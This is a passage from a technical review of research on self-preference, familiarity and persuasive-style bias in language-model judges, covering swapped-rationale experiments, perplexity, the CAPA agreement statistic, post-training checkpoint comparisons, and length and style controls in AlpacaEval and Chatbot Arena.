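Recognition isn't a complete explanation either. Mistral-Small-24B correctly identified its own answers in only 8.3% of all its comparisons, and in 7.1% after the word changes. Yet it picked its own wrong answers in 73% of harmful cases, and its judging improved the most of the four. Its preference is very unlikely to have depended on recognizing its own answers, at least in a way the researchers' question could detect.

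Reducing harmful self-preference also didn't always make a judge more accurate. Accuracy over all discordant pairs, including those where the judge's own answer was right, rose for six of the nine judges, most for Llama-3.1-8B (5.4%), but fell by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3. After the change, DeepSeek-V3 must have switched away from more right answers than wrong ones. Its ILSP and LSP both fell, and its own answer was right in many more pairs than it was wrong.

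Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Harmful self-preference increased, whereas removing all the small differences in wording should have nearly eliminated it if they were the cause. The judges also became better at identifying their own answers, even though style no longer distinguished them.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that when answers no longer differ in style, the judge chooses the one that matches its own. On this account, a judge that answered B about Ilse will prefer B however it is worded. The rivals' right answers also won less often without their original wording, which suggests that the wording had been helping them. But when the judge paraphrased an answer that differed from its own, it may have changed more than the wording, perhaps by dropping the detail that made the case for C convincing or by stating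 it less clearly.

Code allows a stricter check on content, because researchers can run a program against tests before and after changing its style. Mahbub and Feng restyled incorrect solutions by two Llama models and kept only versions that produced the same output on every test. The judges' accuracy in harmful cases rose or stayed level against all six rivals. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and GPT-4o as the rival, it rose from 39% to 50%. Even with the logic unaltered, though, a different layout may have made some errors easier to see.

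### Swapped options and rationales

Mahbub and Feng tested whether a judge favors answers it agrees with or writing in a familiar style by swapping who wrote the rationales. The judge saw its own wrong option with a rationale by the rival, and the rival's right option with a rationale by the judge. It should stay with the wrong option if it favors the answer it agrees with, and switch to the right one if it favors familiar writing.

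The three stronger judges, DeepSeek-V3 and two Llama 4 models, chose the right option more often when they had written the case for it. The two weaker judges, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, became less accurate because a rival's rationale for the wrong option they had originally chosen made them more likely to choose it again. Mahbub and Feng attribute the stronger judges' result to a preference for their own writing, and the weaker judges' result to the rival's argument reinforcing their existing belief.

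Both results could arise simply because judges favour the better rationale, without any effect of familiarity or recognition. Most of a weak judge's rivals were stronger models, so the swap usually gave the wrong option a better rationale. With a strong judge, the swap often gave the right option a better rationale, the judge's own. This would explain why weak judges lost accuracy and strong ones gained it.

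"Better" could refer to style, content or both, because a swapped rationale also has different content. If the judge that answered B has to argue for C, it must attribute Ilse's departure to her sister's trial. It will probably quote the promise from the story, which its original answer dismissed as a passing remark. The rival, now arguing for B, has to leave out its best evidence and look for signs of doubt about the leader. The experiment thus changes which facts appear on each side, along with tone and structure. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they didn't control for persuasiveness, tone or length.

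A cleaner test would have both models write up the same fixed list of points for each option. If a judge still moved towards one model's text, it would be responding mainly to the wording.

### Familiar text

A judge doesn't have to recognise its own writing to favour text that resembles it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

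$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Wataoka and colleagues tested eight models and found particularly strong self-preference in GPT-4. The model judges gave higher ratings than human evaluators did to texts with low perplexity, meaning texts the judge found easy to predict, whether or not the judge had written them. Self-preference may therefore be a side effect, since a model's own text is usually easy for it to predict. This could explain why Mistral-Small-24B favoured its own answers even when it couldn't identify them, and why changing two words had an effect. Because the study compared the judges'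 ratings with human ratings rather than an answer key, it doesn't show that familiar text leads judges to accept wrong answers.

Familiarity and persuasive style are hard to separate when the judge is a model. If post-training pushes many models towards the same polished prose, each can probably predict the others' wording easily. A judge that accepts such an answer may be responding to its polish or its predictability. Human judges can help separate the two, since a model's perplexity can't directly affect a person's verdict.

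Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested judges on selections instead of prose. Ten models picked sets of constraints for a story from a shared pool, then judged one another's picks. Each model's picks followed a recognisable pattern but contained none of its writing. When the judges didn't know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared, and after adjustments for quality and judge strictness, a small preference for other models' picks remained. This supports the idea that self-preference depends on something in the text. However, the task had no correct answers, so the judges had no factual beliefs to defend, and agreement may matter more when they do.

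The bias returned when selections were labelled by source. Judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's, even when the label was false. The judges in Chen and colleagues' study received no such labels, so this mechanism can't explain that study's results.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Shared beliefs can also bias a judge that isn't grading its own answers. To measure how far two models choose the same options, Goel and colleagues developed a statistic called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

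$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

*c*_obs is the average probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that are just as accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. κ adjusts for this expected agreement because accurate models often agree just by being right. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65%, by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

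In their free-text marking experiment, Goel and colleagues used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and calculated the models' similarity (CAPA) from their multiple-choice answers. Across the nine judges, the correlation between the marks a judge gave to different models and those models' similarity to the judge averaged 0.84.

Some of this correlation reflects accuracy, since good models tend to resemble good judges. The researchers therefore removed the part of both marks and similarity that accuracy can predict, then correlated what was left. These partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models. Squared, they mean that similarity accounted for between 12% and 42% of the remaining variation in marks. The correction may be incomplete, because it used multiple-choice accuracy while the judges marked free text, and some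 models may lose more accuracy than others without the options.

CAPA uses only the probabilities of the options, not how an answer reads, so shared error remains a simpler explanation than style. Using a judge from a different model family doesn't reliably prevent shared error, because unrelated models can make the same mistakes.

### Another model's wrong answer

A judge that picks its own wrong answer may do so only because the question is too hard for it. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues introduced a control called the *evaluator-quality baseline*. Suppose a judge answered B about Ilse and picks B over a rival's C. They replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, which might be B or D, and have the judge compare it with the same C. If the judge picks the replacement as often as it picked its own answer, authorship made no difference.

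The score for each question is the probability that the judge picked its own wrong answer minus the probability that it picked the other model's. Where several other models had given a wrong answer, the score is the average across them. Each judge received every pair in both orders. The full study covers 37,448 queries on nine datasets, including repeats of the tests by Chen and colleagues and by Mahbub and Feng.

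The table gives average probabilities (%) for some of the judges. The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Questions and judge | Own wrong answer | Others' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| QuALITY, Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5 | 41.1 | −7.6 |
| QuALITY, Llama-4-Scout | 35.3 | 28.8 | +6.5 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | +0.3 |
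| MMLU, Gemma-2-9B | 33.9 | 39.8 | −5.9 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |

With this control, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed no self-preference on QuALITY and were more likely to choose another model's wrong answer than their own. Llama-4-Scout kept a preference of 6.5 points, less than a fifth of its raw rate. The raw rate ranged from 25% to 53% depending on which rival had given the right answer, and was about twice as high against the two small rivals as against the two large ones. After subtraction, the range was only 5.8 to 8.0 points. Most of the variation in the raw rate therefore came from differences in the rivals' right answers, probably because the small models explained theirs less well.

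Roytburg and colleagues tested only these three judges on QuALITY. They didn't test DeepSeek-V3, so nobody has applied the control to the case where Mahbub and Feng found the clearest overestimate.

On MMLU, by contrast, seven of the 11 judges still showed a statistically significant preference for their own answers. These were the five Qwen models and the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Depending on the judge, other models' wrong answers were picked 31% to 51% of the time, not far from what guessing would produce, but the judge's own wrong answers were picked 19% to 68% of the time. Uncertainty about hard questions therefore does not fully explain the large judges' preference for their own answers on MMLU, though it could account for about two thirds of Qwen2.5-72B's raw rate.

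The full text of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and the abstract on its conference page summarise the overall result in conflicting ways. In the full text, Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, leaving 10.4%. In the abstract, they instead describe the 51% of results that remained statistically significant as covering 89.6% of self-preference. The results for individual judges fit the full text better. However, this average can make the remaining bias look smaller than it is for particular judges, because a judge that prefers other models' wrong answers counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Two of the three judges on QuALITY did so.

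The researchers also measured how undecided the judges were, using binary entropy, which is highest when a judge gives both answers a 50% chance and zero when it is certain. On questions the judge had answered wrongly, its entropy when judging its own answer correlated at 0.85 with its entropy when judging another model's. They take this to suggest that the uncertainty comes from the questions, regardless of who wrote the answers. But entropy is the same for a 70% chance of picking the wrong answer as for a 30% chance, so the judge's preferences could differ greatly even when its entropy is similar.

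### Could persuasive style explain what remains?

Roytburg and colleagues suggest that models may learn to prefer certain styles of persuasion in post-training and then use those styles in their answers, which would explain the preference remaining on MMLU. This is close to the hypothesis in question, but they offer it as a conjecture. They didn't measure the style of the answers, for example by regressing verdicts on length or layout, and they didn't compare models before and after post-training.

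Their control isn't well suited to finding a generally persuasive style either. The other models are also post-trained. If all post-trained models write persuasively, judges will accept the other models' wrong answers more often too, and the subtraction will remove the effect. The remaining difference can reflect persuasive style only if that style is stronger in the judge's own answers or works better on that judge. Persuasive style could therefore cause some of the errors that the baseline attributes to hard questions.

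The reverse comparison, which keeps the answer the same and changes the judge, has a similar limitation. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses it to study self-preference in medical evaluations. Its main measure is the gap between the average rank that outside judges give an answer and the rank given by the model that wrote it. A style that appealed equally to every judge would improve both ranks and leave the gap unchanged.

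The baseline also does not rule out an effect of shared belief, because the other model may have chosen a different wrong option. A judge whose own answer is B will pick B over C more often than it picks D over C, even if the rationales are equally good. In a further test, Roytburg and colleagues kept only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed.

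On average across MMLU, mathematics and code, three judges still favoured their own version of the wrong answer: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. The other eight showed no such preference, with differences between −9.1 and −0.1 points. The exact sizes are uncertain because some averages in this test don't match the main results. For example, Gemma-2-27B has a positive difference on each of the three tasks in the main results, but its average here is −6.8 points with all replacements included.

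Both versions gave the same answer, so agreement with the chosen option can't explain those three judges' preference. Something in their own text made them more likely to accept the wrong answer. It could be persuasive wording, familiar wording or reasoning that was easier for the judge to follow. Judges from unrelated families could help narrow this down by comparing each version with the same right answer. If they also accepted Qwen2.5-72B's version more often, familiarity would be a less likely explanation, and the next step would be to rewrite both versions to make the same points.

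## Judges and writers compared across training stages

Roytburg and colleagues conjecture that models pick up persuasive style in post-training. This is hard to test on finished models because nearly all of them have gone through post-training. Some developers also publish *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved after each training stage. Comparing checkpoints can show whether a stage made the model's answers convince more readers, or made the model respond more strongly to style when it acts as a judge.

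### More predictable writing

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, as both writers and judges. Each family has a base model and checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and after DPO. OLMo-2 also has a checkpoint after a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The researchers suspected that training makes a model's writing more predictable and also makes the model favour predictable writing when it judges. Wataoka and colleagues had already found that fully trained judges overrate text they can easily predict.

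Every checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The other family's base model then measured each story's surprise per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising after SFT than before it, and Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising (a fall in perplexity from 8.2 to 4.9). Later stages didn't reduce surprise any further.

SFT made the writing easier for an outside model to predict, while DPO mainly made it easier for the family's own final model to predict. The researchers measured the second effect by subtracting each story's surprise under the family's base model from its surprise under the final model, so a negative number means that training made the story easier for the family's model to predict. OLMo-2's stories averaged +0.434 from the base model, −0.121 after SFT and −0.567 after DPO. The base figure is exaggerated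 because the base model was scoring its own stories, but the other two don't have this problem.

This supports part of the second link, since post-training pushed these models towards a recognisable way of writing. But predictable writing isn't necessarily persuasive, and stories don't have correct answers as multiple-choice questions do.

### The same checkpoints as judges

Each checkpoint then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini read off the probability that it gave to each story, averaged over both display orders, and fitted

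$$p = a + b\,(\text{difference in surprise}) + c\,(\text{difference in log length})$$

where *p* is the probability of picking the first story. A negative *b* means that the judge prefers the more predictable story.

They also checked whether each judge could tell an intact story from the same words in random order, by asking which text was "better" and, separately, which was "more creative".

| Judge | *b*, asked "better" | Picks intact story, "better" (%) | Picks intact story, "creative" (%) |
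|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100 | 95 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | −0.048 | 97 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | −0.064 | 98 | 47 |
| OLMo-2 final | −0.069 | 98 | 48 |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97 | 88 |
| Zephyr SFT | +0.023 | 88 | 13 |
| Zephyr DPO | +0.076 | 98 | 40 |

If training taught judges to favour predictable writing, *b* should become more negative. From base to final, it fell by only 0.012 in OLMo-2 and rose in Zephyr. The pairs OLMo-2 read differed by about 0.4 nats on average, so its change in *b* amounts to half a percentage point.

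Ten prompts leave a lot of uncertainty, so Nik Khah and Bahreini also calculated how large an increase would be consistent with the data. The largest one-sided 95% upper bound was for OLMo-2's final judge, whose preference for the more predictable story could have grown by up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the widest pairs. The base judge's preference was about 2.6 points, so a doubling remains possible. They chose this calculation after seeing the results and warn that with so few prompts the bounds may be too low.

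Post-trained writers can have an advantage even when the judge has had no post-training. With the OLMo-2 base model measuring surprise, the OLMo-2 base judge had a slope of −0.059, and Zephyr's stories became 0.52 nats less surprising at SFT. Multiplying the two gives an SFT story an advantage of about three points over a base story.

That estimate assumes that the judge was responding to predictability. Every pair contained stories from two different stages, so the more predictable story usually came from the later stage and may simply have been better. When the researchers limited the regression to longer stories and added the difference in stage, the slopes for OLMo-2's DPO and final judges turned slightly positive. They therefore make no claim about whether the judges prefer more or less predictable stories.

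They tried to fix this by producing stories from a single checkpoint that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't work. Sampling more randomly and selecting the less predictable of its ordinary stories both lowered predictability, but both methods also gave some stories that contradicted themselves. The two researchers rated eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge with the same preference might just be recognising better writing, so the researchers didn't run any judges on these pairs.

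### Length and display order

Training changed other habits more. It made both families' judges more sensitive to length, with Zephyr's favoring longer stories and OLMo-2's favoring shorter ones. Assuming natural logarithms, Zephyr's base judge was about 5 points more likely to pick a story as "better" if it was twice as long, and its DPO judge about 12 points more likely. OLMo-2's base judge was about 5 points less likely to pick a story twice as long, and its final judge about 11 points less likely. The software cut stories off at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended mid-sentence, and OLMo-2's judges may have been marking them down for that.

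When asked which story was more creative, judges in both families favoured longer stories more strongly after training. Display order also had more effect, with the average gap between a judge's probabilities in the two orders rising from 0.15 to 0.37 in OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 in Zephyr. However, trained judges failed the scrambled-text test on this same question. Most of them chose mainly by position when the text was scrambled, and Zephyr's SFT judge picked the scrambled version 87% of the time, possibly because it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual".

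These results come from small models judging fiction. On multiple-choice questions, a judge that can answer the question correctly can rate responses by correctness instead of length, and larger judges can answer more questions correctly.

### Beliefs that training instils

Post-training can also change what a judge believes. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate how persuasive a text was from 1 to 7. The one-sentence claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 got a 1. Changing "can" to "cannot" raised the score to 6, although the sentence still gave no evidence. Human raters gave both versions a 1.

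The researchers measured this gap at three stages of Tülu-3, an open post-training recipe. With the first of their four prompts, the gap for misinformation was 2.44 points after SFT, 3.29 after DPO and 3.14 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For harmful claims, it was 1.97, 2.44 and 2.38. The other prompts gave a similar pattern. The comparison didn't include a base model, so it can't show how much of the gap existed before post-training.

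A judge asked to rate rhetoric alone should show no gap between its scores for true and false claims. But on a question with an answer key, a judge that rates true claims higher will make fewer mistakes. The increase in the gap at DPO might therefore mean that the judge knows the facts better, or that it is more willing to base its scores on them.

To rule out accuracy as the explanation, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr. Soriel Anvik, about whom there are no facts. They fine-tuned one copy of OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him and another on 836 documents criticising him. After training on praise, the rating for "Soriel Anvik is honest" rose from 1 to 6, while the rating for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After training on criticism, the rating for "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7. These are the most striking cases, and the reported average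 shifts were between 1.0 and 1.7 points.

This is direct evidence that trained beliefs can change ratings of persuasiveness even when the text stays the same. A model trained on reviews that blamed the expedition's leader for Ilse's departure might find the case for B convincing even if it were clumsily written. However, the training was much more repetitive than normal, with 40 passes through the praise and 500 through the criticism. It also used documents rather than preferences, so the result doesn't show that preference training has the same effect.

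Other work suggests that post-training does improve judges' accuracy. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) tested base and final versions of six model families on 1,792 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated true or false. It measured how much more readily each model called a claim false when it was false than when it was true, on a scale based on the same *z* transformation as *d′*. This difference rose in every family, from 0.70–0.85 in the base versions to 1.11–2.34 in the final ones.

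They also varied the job of the person who had posted the claim, which has no bearing on its truth. Two models trained with the Tülu-3 recipe or its data became more likely to doubt posters with lower-status jobs, by less than one percentage point. One of the two was built on a Llama model, and Meta's own post-training of that model had no such effect. The Tülu-3 results on persuasiveness may also not hold for other developers' recipes.

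### Self-preference before and after post-training

If post-training taught models a style that they then favour as judges, their self-preference should grow. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the DBG score, which is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel of three strong models gives them. The panel's verdicts, called gold judgments, stand in for an answer key on open-ended prompts. They matched human verdicts 74% of the time on 100 prompts.

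Self-preference didn't grow with post-training. In one comparison, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference score was 25.6% as a base model and 0.2% after post-training. But the researchers compared models only within the same training stage, so the answers being judged changed along with the judge.

The base model's high score may also reflect guessing more than self-preference. A judge that guesses will pick its own answers half the time, so if those answers should win only 25% of the time, its DBG score will be 25% without any bias. This could also explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7% against a 70-billion-parameter model, while the 14B version scored 2.1%.

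Chen, Wang and colleagues then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. When the style was "attractive", the score for the Llama-3.1-8B base model against the 70B one fell from 18.7% to 7.2%. The rewriting may have removed a style the judge favored. It may also have improved the weaker model's answers, which would bring the panel's verdict closer to 50% and lower the score of a judge that was guessing.

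Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations also seemed to reduce self-preference, with scores of 2.1% and 1.1% respectively. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper gives two different sets of figures for the versions trained on different data.

### Style passed on by a teacher model

Developers often train a student model on answers written by a teacher model, which can pass on the teacher's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned base models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The three teachers then judged the students' answers to open-ended prompts.

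The leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its win rate when the other student's teacher is. If a student wins 60% with its own teacher and 40% with the other, the average is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The final score averages this over both students. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini it was 23.6%, so each teacher clearly favoured its own student. For students of GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero.

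The student picked up much more of what the teacher favoured by imitating its text than by learning from its choices. When the teachers supplied only preferences between pairs of answers, for use in DPO, the score was 5.2%. Showing the student four of a teacher's answers in the prompt gave −2.7%.

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' work, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers, keeping the meaning but removing one feature at a time. In this test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original tone and rhythm, 9.8% without the formatting, and 11.2% without particular word choices.

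Surface features therefore account for part of the bias on open-ended prompts. The effect was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, which suggests that a multiple-choice test would show less of it. (One sentence in the paper states the opposite, apparently by mistake.)

Like Roytburg and colleagues' control, the leakage score and the DBG score can't detect a style that every judge likes. They are better suited to finding familiarity than general persuasiveness.

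### Base and chat models answering trivia

An answer key makes it possible to check whether judges give post-trained models too much credit. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Soumik's, had base and chat versions of four models answer 400 trivia questions. Human graders marked the answers, as did model judges given reference answers. The table shows the human score and, for two of the model judges, how many points higher the judge's score was.

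| Model | Human score, base → chat | GPT-4 Turbo's excess, base → chat | Llama-3-70B's excess, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 62.50 → 56.00 | −2.00 → −1.50 | +1.75 → +1.00 |
| Llama-2 13B | 72.75 → 56.50 | −1.25 → +2.50 | +2.75 → +7.50 |
| Llama-2 70B | 83.75 → 72.25 | −1.25 → +0.75 | +2.75 → +3.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.75 → 60.75 | −2.00 → −4.25 | +1.75 → +1.75 |

Only the 13B model shows a large increase in undeserved credit from base to chat with both judges. Its chat version almost never matched a reference answer exactly, so its answers may have been formatted unusually, and the paper elsewhere gives a different GPT-4 Turbo score for the base version. Averaged over the other three models, the undeserved credit from each judge is practically the same for base and chat answers.

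This result doesn't support the style hypothesis, but style had little chance to affect the judgments in this test. The answers were a few words long with no rationale, and the judges could check them directly against the references.

The chat models made a different kind of mistake from the base models. On the 400 questions, Llama-2 70B's chat version named a plausible but wrong person or thing much more often than its base version did. Asked which British artist made *The First Real Target*, the base model correctly answered Peter Blake, while the chat model answered Patrick Caulfield, also a British artist. A judge without a reference answer might miss this error, which is easy to catch with one.

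### The missing comparison

A direct test of post-training would have each checkpoint write a rationale for the same option on the same question. The same judges would read all the rationales, and the experimenter would check their verdicts against the answer key. No published study appears to do this across the stages of an ordinary post-training recipe.

A comparison across training stages has to hold the answer option fixed, because training also changes which option a model picks. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions fell after post-training, mostly at SFT. Otherwise, if judges accept more of the final model's errors, the cause may be more persuasive writing or more tempting wrong options.

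Wen and colleagues came closest to this comparison, because they compared false-positive rates for rationales defending the same wrong option before and after RLHF. But their model mostly couldn't read the stories it argued about, so its training was unlike ordinary post-training.

Some persuasion studies also vary the writer's training, but their tasks have no answer key. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), extra training for persuasiveness made open models more persuasive, and a reward model helped more than SFT. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), SFT on persuasive text raised average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178, and preference optimisation had no measurable further effect. In *SAD* (2026), a study of argumentative dialogue, a GPT-4.1 judge rated models trained with DPO as more persuasive than those trained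 with SFT alone. The developers in these studies deliberately trained models to be persuasive or better at arguing, whereas the hypothesis is about whether ordinary training does this as a side effect.

Combining the existing results doesn't replace the missing test. Nik Khah and Bahreini varied both writer and judge but used stories. AlDahoul and Zaki used questions with known answers but varied only the judge. Thakur and colleagues varied the answering model but collected no rationales. None of these designs would show whether a trained style affects only trained judges or matters only when the judge doesn't know the answer.

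Comparing only the first and last checkpoints wouldn't show that preference training was the cause either. In the story experiment, the writing became more predictable to an outside model at SFT, and copying a teacher's answers passed on more bias than learning from its preferences. Yang and colleagues likewise found that most sycophancy was already present by the end of SFT. The gap in persuasiveness ratings, however, clearly grew at DPO.

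The test is harder to run on base models because they don't reliably follow an instruction to defend an option. Researchers can put worked examples in the prompt, but the base model will tend to copy their style. If a post-trained model wrote the examples, the base model's rationales could sound post-trained too.

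## Estimating the effect of style separately from correctness

Post-training changes how often a model is right as well as how it writes, so judges could accept more of a later checkpoint's answers for either reason. A regression can separate the two by giving each its own weight. For two answers A and B to the same question,

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{choose A}) = \beta_c(c_A - c_B) + \beta_s(s_A - s_B)$$

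The logit of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the inverse of the logistic function. Correctness *c* is 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 otherwise. Style *s* is 1 for a persuasive answer and 0 for a plain one. The model is again Bradley-Terry, but the weights now describe what influences a judge's choice instead of what raises a reward model's score.

### A worked case

Suppose a judge sees discordant pairs in which one answer is persuasive and the other plain. It picks the right answer 90% of the time when that answer is the persuasive one, and 70% of the time when it is the plain one. Then

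$$\beta_c + \beta_s = \text{logit}(0.9) \approx 2.20, \qquad \beta_c - \beta_s = \text{logit}(0.7) \approx 0.85$$

Half the sum gives β_c ≈ 1.52, and half the difference gives β_s ≈ 0.675. These estimates also predict the judge's choices on pairs it hasn't seen. It should pick the right answer about 82% of the time when both answers have the same style, and the persuasive one about 66% of the time when both are right or both are wrong.

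The judge's measured accuracy depends on how often the more persuasive answer is right. If it is right in 80% of pairs, accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86%. If it is right in half of them, accuracy is 80%, and if it is right in only a fifth, 74%. The same judge could therefore look good on one benchmark and mediocre on another just because the benchmarks differ in this proportion.

Even when style favours the right answer in half the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half, accuracy is 80% rather than 82%. Style lowers this judge's accuracy by 12 points when it favours the wrong answer but raises it by only 8 when it favours the right one, because the logistic curve flattens near 100%. The net loss of two points also understates how often style affects the judge's choice, since the error rate is 30% when style favours the wrong answer and 10% when it favours the right one.

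Precise estimates need a fair amount of data. With 100 pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for β_s runs from about 0.28 to 1.07.

### Checking the model

Two coefficients can always fit two percentages exactly, so the discordant pairs alone can't show whether the formula is right. Pairs of equal correctness provide a test, because the formula predicts the same preference for style whether both answers are right or both are wrong.

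The hedging experiment by Datta and Baitalik fails this check. When both answers were right, their judge almost always chose the confident one, which implies a very large β_s. When both were wrong, it mostly declared ties, and its remaining verdicts imply a β_s of only 1.35. A single style coefficient would misdescribe that judge, although the basic formula does not allow for ties.

Mixing easy and hard questions causes a subtler error. Suppose β_s is 1 on every question, while β_c is 4 on the easy half and 0 on the hard half. The judge then picks the right answer in these shares of pairs (%):

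| Questions | Right answer persuasive | Right answer plain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.3 | 95.3 |
| Hard | 73.1 | 26.9 |
| All | 86.2 | 61.1 |

Applying the formula to the bottom row gives β_s ≈ 0.69, almost a third too low. The average also hides that nearly all the harm happens on the hard questions. A regression therefore needs a measure of how hard each question is for the judge.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

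The best-known adjustments for style come from open-ended evaluation, where there is no answer key. AlpacaEval tests models on 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with one from a fixed baseline, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the model's answer. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

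Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, they fitted

$$\text{logit}\,P(m \text{ wins}) = \theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{len})}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x$$

The θ terms are the general strengths of the two models. Δlen is the difference in length, and the tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. The coefficient φ is the effect of length, estimated separately for each model. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the probabilities over all instructions.

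"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its adjustment for length by asking models to be concise or detailed. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but its raw win rate fell to 22.9% when told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when told to be detailed. After the adjustment, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The remaining loss for concise answers may be leftover length bias, or the short answers may have omitted something useful.

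The adjustment changed the ranking too. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, which wrote short answers, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Three open models tuned on preferences lost eight places each. Dubois and colleagues report that the largest losses were mainly among open models trained with RLHF, which they consider consistent with developers having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers. This pattern fits the first link of the style hypothesis, though nobody checked whether the longer answers were less accurate.

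The adjusted ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.98, up from 0.94, although the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Arena's ranking came from people's votes, and its operators had not yet begun adjusting it for style. The closer match suggests that the judge had overvalued length more than people do, but it doesn't show that the adjusted score is a better measure of correctness.

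### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's operators took a similar approach to human votes. As LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains, the site already rated models with a Bradley-Terry regression. Style control adds four features to it:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{A wins}) = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k, \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

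Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. The features *f* are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. Dividing by the sum measures each difference relative to the two answers' combined total, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three markdown features. If normalising means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of otherwise even contests.

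The table gives overall ranks before and after the adjustment, for different sets of features.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

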